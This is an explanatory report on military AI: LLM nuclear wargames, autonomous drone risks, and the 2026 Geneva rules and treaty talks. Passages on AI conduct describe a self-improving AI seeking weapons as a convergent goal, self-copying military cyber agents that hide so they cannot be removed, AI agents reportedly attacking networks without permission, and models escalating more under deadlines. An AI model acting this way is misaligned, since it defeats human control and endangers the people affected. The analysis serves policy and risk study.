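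The models also made their decisions alone. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Governments are debating whether a human must always make them. A model is more likely to advise a commander who has only minutes to decide and follows the advice without checking it. A game between two models cannot measure this danger. A better experiment would give military officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

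The games are better evidence about how a model's behaviour changes with its situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75%. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it seem far more restrained than it was. Armed forces that use models for planning should therefore test them under time pressure and in losing positions, and repeat the tests with each new model.

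### Cheap weapons for mass killing

Stuart Russell, who presented the 2015 open letter on AI weapons, has made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. In "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A factory could make them cheaply, and a million would fit in a shipping container. Because they need no pilots, one person could release them all at once. The attacker could also program them to target a particular group, such as all the men in a city or all the members of an ethnic group.

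The important difference from older weapons is that an attacker needs fewer people. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) explains that a million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them. An attacker with autonomous weapons needs people to build and launch them, but not to aim each one. Automating tanks would not have this effect, because tanks are expensive. Russell told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than using tanks that cost about $9 million each.

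Nobody has shown that tiny attack drones work. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) put the size of a fully autonomous quadcopter at about 50 centimetres, because it had to carry a processor and enough power. Special-purpose chips could eventually shrink it to a few centimetres, but a drone that small would have a short range and would struggle against wind and closed doors. An attacker would also have to make huge numbers of them undetected and get them close to the victims.

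Restricting sales of advanced chips would do little to stop an attacker. The Jetson Orin NX, which is related to the modules found in the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, performs about 100 trillion operations a second. Simmons-Edler and colleagues noted in 2024 that American export controls applied to chips at least 48 times as powerful.

Maas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because of their cost and limits on production. That conclusion looks weaker now, because Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. If one drone in five killed someone, killing a million people would take 5 million drones, slightly more than Ukraine planned to buy. Most of Ukraine's drones had human pilots, so the comparison shows only that production on this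 scale is possible. A state could probably afford such an attack, but a terrorist group would find it very hard to hide the factory.

Human extinction would mean killing eight billion people, which at the same rate would take 40 billion drones. Ukraine would need nearly 9,000 years to buy that many at the pace it planned for 2025. Production could grow a great deal, but the attacker would also have to find people in every village and shelter on Earth while those people fought back.

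### What autonomous weapons have done so far

In August 2026, experts said there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people, according to the AFP report *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026). The same article quotes Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross as saying that armed forces already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Both statements can be true because most autonomous weapons target objects, although their strikes also kill people. Torpedoes that home in on the sound of a ship date from the Second World War, and Israel's Harpy, a flying munition from the late 1980s, searches for enemy radars.

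The experts must also be leaving out anti-personnel mines, which fit the Red Cross's definition and have killed people for generations.

Campaigners say autonomous weapons have attacked people in isolated cases, and the one they cite most often is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology goes further and says that Kargus hunted them autonomously. The panel did not say which weapon hit whom, whether any Kargu was operating without a human at the time, or whether one killed anybody. The head of STM, the manufacturer, has said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The case is therefore poor evidence that a Kargu chose a person to kill, though it is good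 evidence that the weapon was on the battlefield.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger but still incomplete. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, carries an Nvidia module for tracking targets, but a pilot may still choose the targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that weapons in Ukraine had already made lethal decisions with no human directly involved at the moment of firing. They acknowledged that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

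The Zaporizhzhia attack is better documented. But even if the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was probably looking for propane tanks, which doesn't contradict what the experts told AFP. Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a Ukrainian test in which drones reportedly had full authority to kill. That test might contradict the experts if Kyiv or an independent investigator confirmed the details.

To settle a case, investigators would have to show that the software's list of targets included people, that nobody chose or approved the victim, and that this weapon hit that person. The best evidence would be the code and the flight log, recovered from the wreckage and checked by experts from neither side. Video, radio recordings and the operators' testimony would also help. A missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering by radio, but some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a fibre-optic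 cable, so investigators would have to rule that out too.

This evidence is hard to get. The explosion can destroy the drone's memory, and the same drone model may be able to fly with or without a pilot. Armies rarely have a reason to publish their logs. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Would autonomous weapons protect civilians?

The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they could be more precise than soldiers. According to Russell's essay, American and British diplomats have argued in Geneva that automatic target identification can reduce the danger to civilians by improving speed and accuracy. A machine does not get tired or frightened, and it can hold its fire without putting a crew at risk. If it recognises legitimate targets better than a person, each attack should kill fewer civilians.

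This could be true for some weapons in some places, such as a drone looking for tanks in open country. Finding out would require data from real attacks, and armed forces have published little that would let outsiders compare autonomous weapons with piloted ones. Tests in one place may not predict results in another. For example, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) point out that software trained on vehicles in forests can misidentify vehicles in deserts.

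Russell accepts that machines may become better than people at recognising targets, but objects that the argument that this would reduce civilian deaths assumes armed forces would use autonomous weapons in the same way as piloted drones. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) compares this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. If autonomy halved civilian deaths per attack but tripled the number of attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

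The value of precision also depends on what the user wants to hit. A drone that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians would help a lawful army spare civilians, but it would also help an army that wants to kill civilians find them. Precision does little to prevent escalation, because an accurate strike on a radar station can still start a war.

### Arms races that cut testing

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) describe how uncertainty could drive an arms race in autonomous weapons. Governments do not know how well their rivals' weapons work, so they overestimate them rather than risk falling behind. Each government's spending then alarms the others into spending more. Armed forces come under pressure to deploy weapons before testing them properly, and some governments may look for conflicts in which to try out their weapons.

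Military AI can fail in ways that peacetime tests miss. Engineers who keep adjusting a weapon for one test site may make it worse everywhere else. Its users might not discover the problem until a war, when it attacks the wrong target, perhaps one belonging to a country that was not yet fighting.

Commanders have their own reasons to test weapons, because unreliable ones lose battles and can kill friendly troops. Maas and colleagues add that buying and adopting new military technology is slow, and that conspicuous failures can delay it further. These pressures are weaker for cheap drones in wartime, when an army may accept many failures to get a few hits, and much stronger for expensive weapons and nuclear systems. An arms race would make the mistakes that start an escalation more likely, though it would not kill millions by itself. Some governments may also race to build superintelligence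 for military advantage, which raises separate problems.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Rulers depend on soldiers to obey them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with machines in place of soldiers would not face such a refusal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn in a 2024 paper that weapons able to replace soldiers on the ground could threaten representative government without safeguards against tyrannical use.

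A ruler could replace most of the army and police with machines, use them to crush protests, and no longer need to keep many people loyal. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as an existential catastrophe, even if nearly everyone survived.

That outcome requires several more assumptions. The machines would have to handle crowds and search buildings, which is harder than striking a vehicle. The ruler would still need engineers, mechanics and factory workers, any of whom could sabotage the machines or refuse to help. However, a few hundred engineers may be easier to bribe or watch than a hundred thousand soldiers. The regime would also have to last indefinitely and control the whole world, or at least face no rival able to overthrow it. A dictatorship confined to one country would be terrible for the people living there, but it would not be an existential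 catastrophe.

### A misaligned system with weapons

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that military power is a "convergent" goal for an AI system that improves itself, meaning that it would be useful for almost any other goal the system might have. A system that expected people or other AI systems to interfere with its plans would have a reason to acquire weapons. It might take control of weapons that an army had connected to it, or build its own.

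In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar argue that AI safety researchers usually describe loss of control too vaguely. They describe a more concrete danger, in which an armed force builds an AI system to attack computer networks. The system copies itself and hides in many places so that the enemy can't remove it. If it attacks unintended targets, its makers may be unable to remove it either, and the copies could keep disrupting power, water and hospitals.

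This scenario requires fewer assumptions than a robot uprising, because an army would have its own reasons to make the system hard to delete. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can already attack outside networks without permission. To cause a global catastrophe, copies of the system would have to keep finding computers to run on and defeat defenders in many countries. The resulting failures would also have to last long enough to kill a million people.

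### Which routes survive the objections?

Escalation is the most plausible route to a global catastrophe, particularly if an arms race has made the weapons less reliable. Nuclear weapons already exist, so AI would only have to contribute to a decision to use them. Maas and colleagues judge the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the use of AI in nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* likewise says military AI could raise the risk of war between great powers.

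Such a war could kill far more than a million people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how much soot there would be. Even if the estimate is right, billions of people would survive, so the result would be catastrophic but probably not existential.

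A state could still commit mass killing with cheap drones, and the deaths could perhaps reach Maas's threshold of one million. More accurate weapons would make such an attack easier, so objections about precision do not weaken this concern.

An unremovable ruler or a misaligned AI could in principle cause an existential catastrophe without a nuclear war, but these routes rest on the most assumptions. Today's drones and missiles depend on people to make, repair and rearm them. A ruler or an AI system that lost those people's cooperation would soon run out of working weapons.

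## What would the proposed rules on autonomous weapons forbid and require?

Diplomats in Geneva have agreed on the outline of rules that would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). The rules would require people to control other autonomous weapons well enough to use them lawfully. Most of this restates duties that armed forces already have. The rules would not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and so far they are not legally binding.

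The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body open to all 128 parties to the CCW, spent three years writing the text and formally adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text is officially "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material for a future agreement. In November the parties gave experts until 2028 to turn the elements into an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

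The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, along with a series of earlier drafts (UNODA, 2026). One draft, dated 18 December 2025, sets out a full list of provisions on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Automatic transcripts of the last session, such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), show how delegates changed the text. These transcripts are not official records and often render "LAWS" as "loss".

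### The two-tier approach

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Some countries treat privately owned guns this way, banning machine guns and licensing hunting rifles.

The approach resolves little until governments decide which weapons to ban. The Geneva talks have been about banning weapons that do not comply with existing international law, according to bdnews24 (2026). Under such a ban, a government would keep any weapon it believes complies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, whether or not their owners believe they comply.

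Delegates who supported the two-tier approach fought hard over the wording of a prohibition. In the draft of 3 September, paragraph 31 said "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" certain weapons. Russia preferred "must not be used" and called the change stylistic, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Norway, Switzerland, Austria and others wanted to keep the explicit prohibition, though Norway accepted that the two versions meant roughly the same. Russia seems to have won, because a day later Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that used "must". The new wording hardly changes the meaning, but supporters of a treaty lost a sentence they could have copied into it.

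### Which weapons count as autonomous

The GGE on LAWS draft of December defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition includes systems that only damage objects, despite the word "lethal" in the official name. It also includes systems whose operators have set the parameters of the target, for example by telling them to look for tanks.

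The September version of this definition is in paragraph 25. Hours before the group adopted it, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegates understood it, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rules by selling a weapon as a piloted drone with an autonomous mode for emergencies.

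The American definition, which Sari (2026) quotes, also depends on what a weapon "can" do. Definitions this broad include close-in naval guns such as the Phalanx, in service since 1980. Weapons that meet the definition are subject to the rules but not necessarily banned.

In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group, which implies that a weapon limited to that formation falls outside the definition. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, it counts as autonomous because the weapon selects which tanks to attack. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had supported adding "specific" because it might make the text more precise. Without the word, a government could have argued that "all tanks in the province" was a group its officers had chosen.

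The definition may still change. In den Bosch called it "a working characterization". The December draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a government could, for example, seek an exemption for missile defences.

### What the text would forbid

The December draft would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if:

- the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason;
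- its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances;
- its users aim it at civilians or civilian objects.

All of this is already illegal, whether or not a machine selects the target. The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate is still useful, because it applies an old rule against indiscriminate attacks to cases where users do not know exactly what the weapons will hit. Under this ban, the same weapon can also be legal in one place and illegal in another.

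The United States told the group that it had longstanding technical concerns about the paragraphs on unforeseeable effects and on attacks against civilians, and that these paragraphs overlapped with others. By the next day, the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from number 38 to 37, so the group had apparently cut or merged an earlier paragraph.

Russia proposed adding a sentence, taken from the group's 2019 report, that lists risks governments should consider, including "loss of control of the system" and acquisition by terrorists. Here, loss of control means that an army can no longer direct one of its weapons, which is much narrower than humanity losing control of advanced AI. The group probably did not adopt the sentence in that form, because it began by mentioning the design and development of weapons, and the final text mentions neither, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks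 on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Control and human judgement

The central requirement of the GGE on LAWS draft is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The amount of control can vary with the situation, so a commander might supervise a torpedo in the open sea less closely than a drone over a town. The draft lists measures that governments should take:

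- use the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that users can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the attack;
- make sure the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself;
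- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft gives no figures for any of these limits. An attack could last twenty minutes or two weeks, provided the users could still anticipate its effects. The rule can therefore cover very different weapons, but violations are hard to prove because two competent officers could disagree about how long is too long.

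The words "and/or" weaken the fourth measure. A drone without an antenna, like those over Zaporizhzhia, could comply if it had a timer that destroyed it after half an hour. Nobody could call it back before then, even if a school bus stopped beside the target. The duty to call off an unlawful attack would not apply to such a drone, because it covers only attacks that can feasibly be called off.

In September the phrase became "control and human judgement". A researcher from Nottingham University objected that "human" no longer applied to "control", and asked the group to restore it. The worry is that a government could count a program that aborts bad attacks as "control". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought the draft of 3 September still recognised that people exercise control, so the change may matter less than the objection suggests.

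Paragraph 36 of that draft, on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement, also contained the words "as feasible". Sri Lanka asked the chair to delete them because they could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. The objection is reasonable, because armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for acting faster than people, and in a fast battle a commander could often say that human judgement was not feasible. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility in the parts of the text about human judgement.

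Stop Killer Robots also feared that governments would treat the listed measures as optional. Russia would probably be content with that. It told a preparatory meeting later in September that human control is important but that each state should decide what form that control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Legal reviews, testing and accountability

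Under the December draft, governments "should" review whether a new autonomous weapon is legal, "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the phrase about legal obligations because it thought the whole section should become the basis for legal rules.

By September the text said that governments "must" carry out the reviews, which sounds stronger, but only in accordance with their obligations under the international law that applies to them. The existing duty to review new weapons comes from Additional Protocol I. Türkiye has not joined that treaty and objected to wording taken from it. Türkiye reads the text as creating no duty for governments that have no duty to review their weapons today.

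Delegates also disagreed about reviewing weapons after an army modifies them. The December draft calls for a review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. On 3 September, the United States said it could not accept the paragraph as it then stood, and Russia wanted to delete it. Brazil called it "absolutely central". Brazil has the better argument, because a software update can change which objects a drone attacks without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. A review of the original drone would then provide little information about the one in use.

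The December draft calls for testing weapons with realistic simulations of how they will operate, and for training commanders and operators. It also calls on governments to reduce bias in the data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The July 2026 draft went further and required weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Nottingham researcher proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon works correctly, and predictability as users' ability to anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Traceability would mean keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what the weapon did, and explainability would mean that people can understand why it did it. A drone that correctly identified tanks in 99 out of 100 tests might be called reliable even if nobody could explain its one failure.

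By 3 September the draft no longer included explainability, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains none of the four. This weakens the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, because an army could still run tests to show that its weapon passes, but the text no longer specifies what to test for.

The chair told the preparatory meeting that the final text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. An earlier draft had required governments to ensure that people actually understood them, but he thought this would be difficult to guarantee. Failing to read a weapon's manual, for example, might have put a commander in breach of the earlier draft but might not breach the final text.

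Under the GGE on LAWS draft, people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Governments must investigate possible violations and take appropriate action. But the investigations are internal, so Russia would investigate the Zaporizhzhia attack itself. The draft creates no outside body to receive reports or examine wreckage.

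### What delegates took out

The most important deletion was former paragraph 34. Under the December version, governments "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except for the few they need for training or developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Germany, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines expressed regret or concern, and Germany stated for the record that it still wants the subject included in any future negotiations.

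Without paragraph 34, a government could build and store weapons that would be illegal to use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had the same gap. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and several countries built up large stocks before later treaties banned possession too.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and stockpiling unlawful weapons | "Shall refrain" | Chair removes the paragraph on 3 September |
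| Who exercises control | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Which law applies | International law, especially IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No mention |
| Design and development | Governments must take the rules into account | No mention |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Not yet included | Added by July, gone from the final text |
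| Types of target | Only "military objects" | Removed by July |
| Legal reviews | "Should" | "Must", but only under each state's own obligations |

The chair described the scope slightly differently from Human Rights Watch, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law.

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. It said that delegates had deleted important paragraphs and that some of the changes were fundamental and "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among those that weakened the text. The timing supports Austria's claim that changes came late. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes the chair taking observers through his draft as early as January,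 but predictability, reliability and traceability disappeared from the text between 3 September and its adoption.

On 3 September the United States objected to a statement that international humanitarian law applies regardless of the technology used, because some rules concern particular technologies, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Russia said it had never heard the objection before, and the United States replied that it had raised it at previous sessions. Austria called the agreement on the core elements "no minor feat" and wanted to use them as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

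### Türkiye's reading

Before the group adopted the text, Türkiye said for the record that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It reads every "must" as a duty that a state already has under treaties it has joined or other law that binds it. In its view, "control and human judgement" sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require anyone to control a weapon directly and constantly. Türkiye also said that the text should not be a step towards a binding agreement.

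Türkiye is right that the text creates no obligations, and France, which supported the report, said the same. The report is not a treaty, so a court could not convict a commander for breaking paragraph 36.

The content might still add to existing law if governments later made it binding. No general rule of IHL requires a weapon to have a self-destruct mechanism, or forbids it to learn during an attack, as long as its users can comply with the law in other ways. Rules on these points would create new duties for many states. The prohibitions would change much less, because they mostly repeat existing law. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, makes a similar point when it asks for additions so that the text "does not merely restate" IHL.

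### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. This wording resembles the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

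The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that weapons built for war would spread to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to terrorists and other armed groups.

Some battlefields contain no civilians, such as a strip of trenches that everyone but the soldiers fled years ago. The concern about soldiers who surrender still applies there, and an army that owned such weapons could also use them elsewhere. Russia opposes any new rules. It told the preparatory meeting that it sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons can already have significant advantages under international humanitarian law.

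The proposed ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so a drone that attacks tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crews. A tank is much easier to recognise than a person's intention to fight or to surrender, for example by lying down, so this distinction is less arbitrary than it can seem.

Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature would protect civilian vehicles and buildings that are lawful targets only while soldiers use them. Armed forces would give up using autonomous weapons against bridges, fuel depots and requisitioned lorries, even when these are lawful targets, but could still attack them with weapons that a person aims.

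The December draft already had a similar limit, to "military objects". The ICRC treats this limit as an earlier version of its own proposal, though the draft did not include the words "by nature".

### Four weapons under the rules

The following examples apply the chair's reading of paragraph 25 and the other provisions of the December draft.

The text does not apply to a remotely piloted drone whose pilot chooses the target and decides when to strike, because the drone is not autonomous. But if the drone also has software that can select and attack targets by itself, then on the chair's reading it counts as autonomous whenever an army uses it, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

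**A drone that follows a target its operator chose.** An operator marks one armoured vehicle, and the drone tracks and hits it even if the radio link fails. American policy classifies such weapons as "semi-autonomous", a category that includes "fire and forget" missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The drone would also fall outside paragraph 25, provided it cannot choose another vehicle if it loses the first.

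The ICRC's proposed ban would not change this result even if the target were a soldier, because it applies only to autonomous weapons. The operator would still have to obey international humanitarian law, which protects the soldier if he surrenders during the chase.

A munition that searches an area for radars is autonomous, because nobody has chosen the particular radar it will attack. If a commander knows of three enemy radars, and no civilian ones, in a square 20 kilometres across, sending the munition there for two hours could be legal, provided tests show that it recognises those radars reliably. A square 100 kilometres across has 25 times the area and might include an airport. Using the same munition there could be illegal if it might mistake the airport's radar for a military one.

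The ICRC's proposed rules would still allow attacks on military radars. They would forbid the commander from sending the munition against the airport's radar if the enemy air force had started using that radar, although IHL might allow the attack.

**A drone that hunts people matching a profile** is clearly autonomous, but the GGE text does not automatically ban it. If the profile is "adult men", the drone cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so using it would be illegal. If the profile is "person in this uniform carrying a rifle", a government could claim that the drone complies with IHL in an area without civilians, though it would still have to explain how the drone recognises someone who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC's proposal would make both drones illegal to develop or use, even in an area without civilians.

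| Weapon | Autonomous under paragraph 25? | Result under the GGE text | Result with the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No, unless it can also select targets itself | Ordinary IHL applies | No change |
| Drone following a chosen target | No, unless it can switch targets | Ordinary IHL applies | No change |
| Munition searching for radars | Yes | Legal if users can anticipate and limit its effects | Legal only against military radars |
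| Drone hunting people | Yes | Depends on the profile and the place | Banned |

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. If its operators chose that one petrol station as the target, Russia could argue that the drone was not autonomous. If they told it to find propane tanks, it was autonomous, because they had given it a category of target rather than a specific one. In that case the ICRC's second addition would have forbidden the attack even if the station had been supplying the Ukrainian army, because a petrol station is not military by nature.

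## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons because governments discuss them in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any member can block a decision, and Russia, the United States and Israel oppose binding rules. In November 2026, the CCW's 128 parties extended the talks by two years without settling that dispute. Most governments say they want a treaty, and they could write one outside the CCW without the objectors, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but several of the strongest armies would probably not join.

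### Twelve years of talks

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. At their 2016 review conference they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The principles confirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use, but do not ban any weapons.

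At the next review conference, in December 2021, members promised only to "intensify" their efforts. ICRC (2021) called this a missed opportunity but was confident that governments would find a path to a binding instrument the following year, which they did not do. In November 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA. The Netherlands chaired the group, and its Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called this wording a "carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It let governments for and against a treaty work on the same text, which the group adopted in September 2026.

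Support for a treaty grew during that work. WILPF, a feminist peace organisation, reports that over 40 states backed negotiations based on the draft when the March 2026 session opened, and over 70 did by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among these states, just over half the membership.

Half is not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. The rule has kept the major military powers in the convention, since they can't be outvoted, but it also lets any one of them block a treaty. CCW members last adopted a binding protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. They have not agreed on new limits for any type of weapon since 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines.

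In October 2026 a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and then present a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) put a proposal for treaty negotiations to the November review conference.

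### The November conference

Russia objected to the agenda on the first morning, Monday 16 November. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia opposed the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and that delegates had to continue in informal meetings. On Thursday Russia demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

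The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposal and said governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months (РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*). The ban on cluster munitions took about that long to negotiate, but the governments involved had chosen to take part and broadly wanted a ban.

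Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary, *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The two governments differed mostly in tactics, since neither would accept a commitment to binding rules. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds Israel to the countries that held up the talks, mainly because they did not want a binding result.

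The positions of some European governments are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in an October statement, but Antena 3 lists both among the countries that opposed a binding law in November. Both summaries draw on the Guardian. Head Topics reports that France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, which might explain why reporters placed it on both sides. Britain did not back the October statement. China abstained when the UN first voted on these weapons in 2023, but Antena 3 reports that China and Ukraine were now willing to support a new protocol.

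The delegates reached a compromise at about 4.30 on Saturday morning.

### What the mandate means

Under the compromise, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and one option is a "binding protocol".

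The people involved describe this in very different ways:

- Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, said the CCW had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to Anews. He expects the next two years to clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).
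- Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".
- The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.
- Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

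The 128 countries agreed that the group must now produce an actual instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate required only elements of one. This is more than Tegmark suggests, but less than the opening of formal negotiations that ABC Color reported. Russia can still veto any sentence of the instrument, as well as its legal status.

The exact verb in dispute probably matters less than how far apart governments' positions are. In 2002 CCW members agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions without stating that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but their positions were further apart and the talks collapsed in 2011. States that want strict rules can also use the veto. About 50 states rejected the 2011 draft because it would have permitted many weapons that a stronger treaty already banned,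 and supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons could do the same to a weak text in 2028.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has no veto, so its votes better show what governments want. It votes on each disarmament resolution twice. The First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, approves a draft in October or November, and the same countries vote again in the plenary, usually in December. The totals differ mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes, and news reports often confuse the two counts.

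| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the Geneva elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Expected in early December | Negotiation of an instrument |

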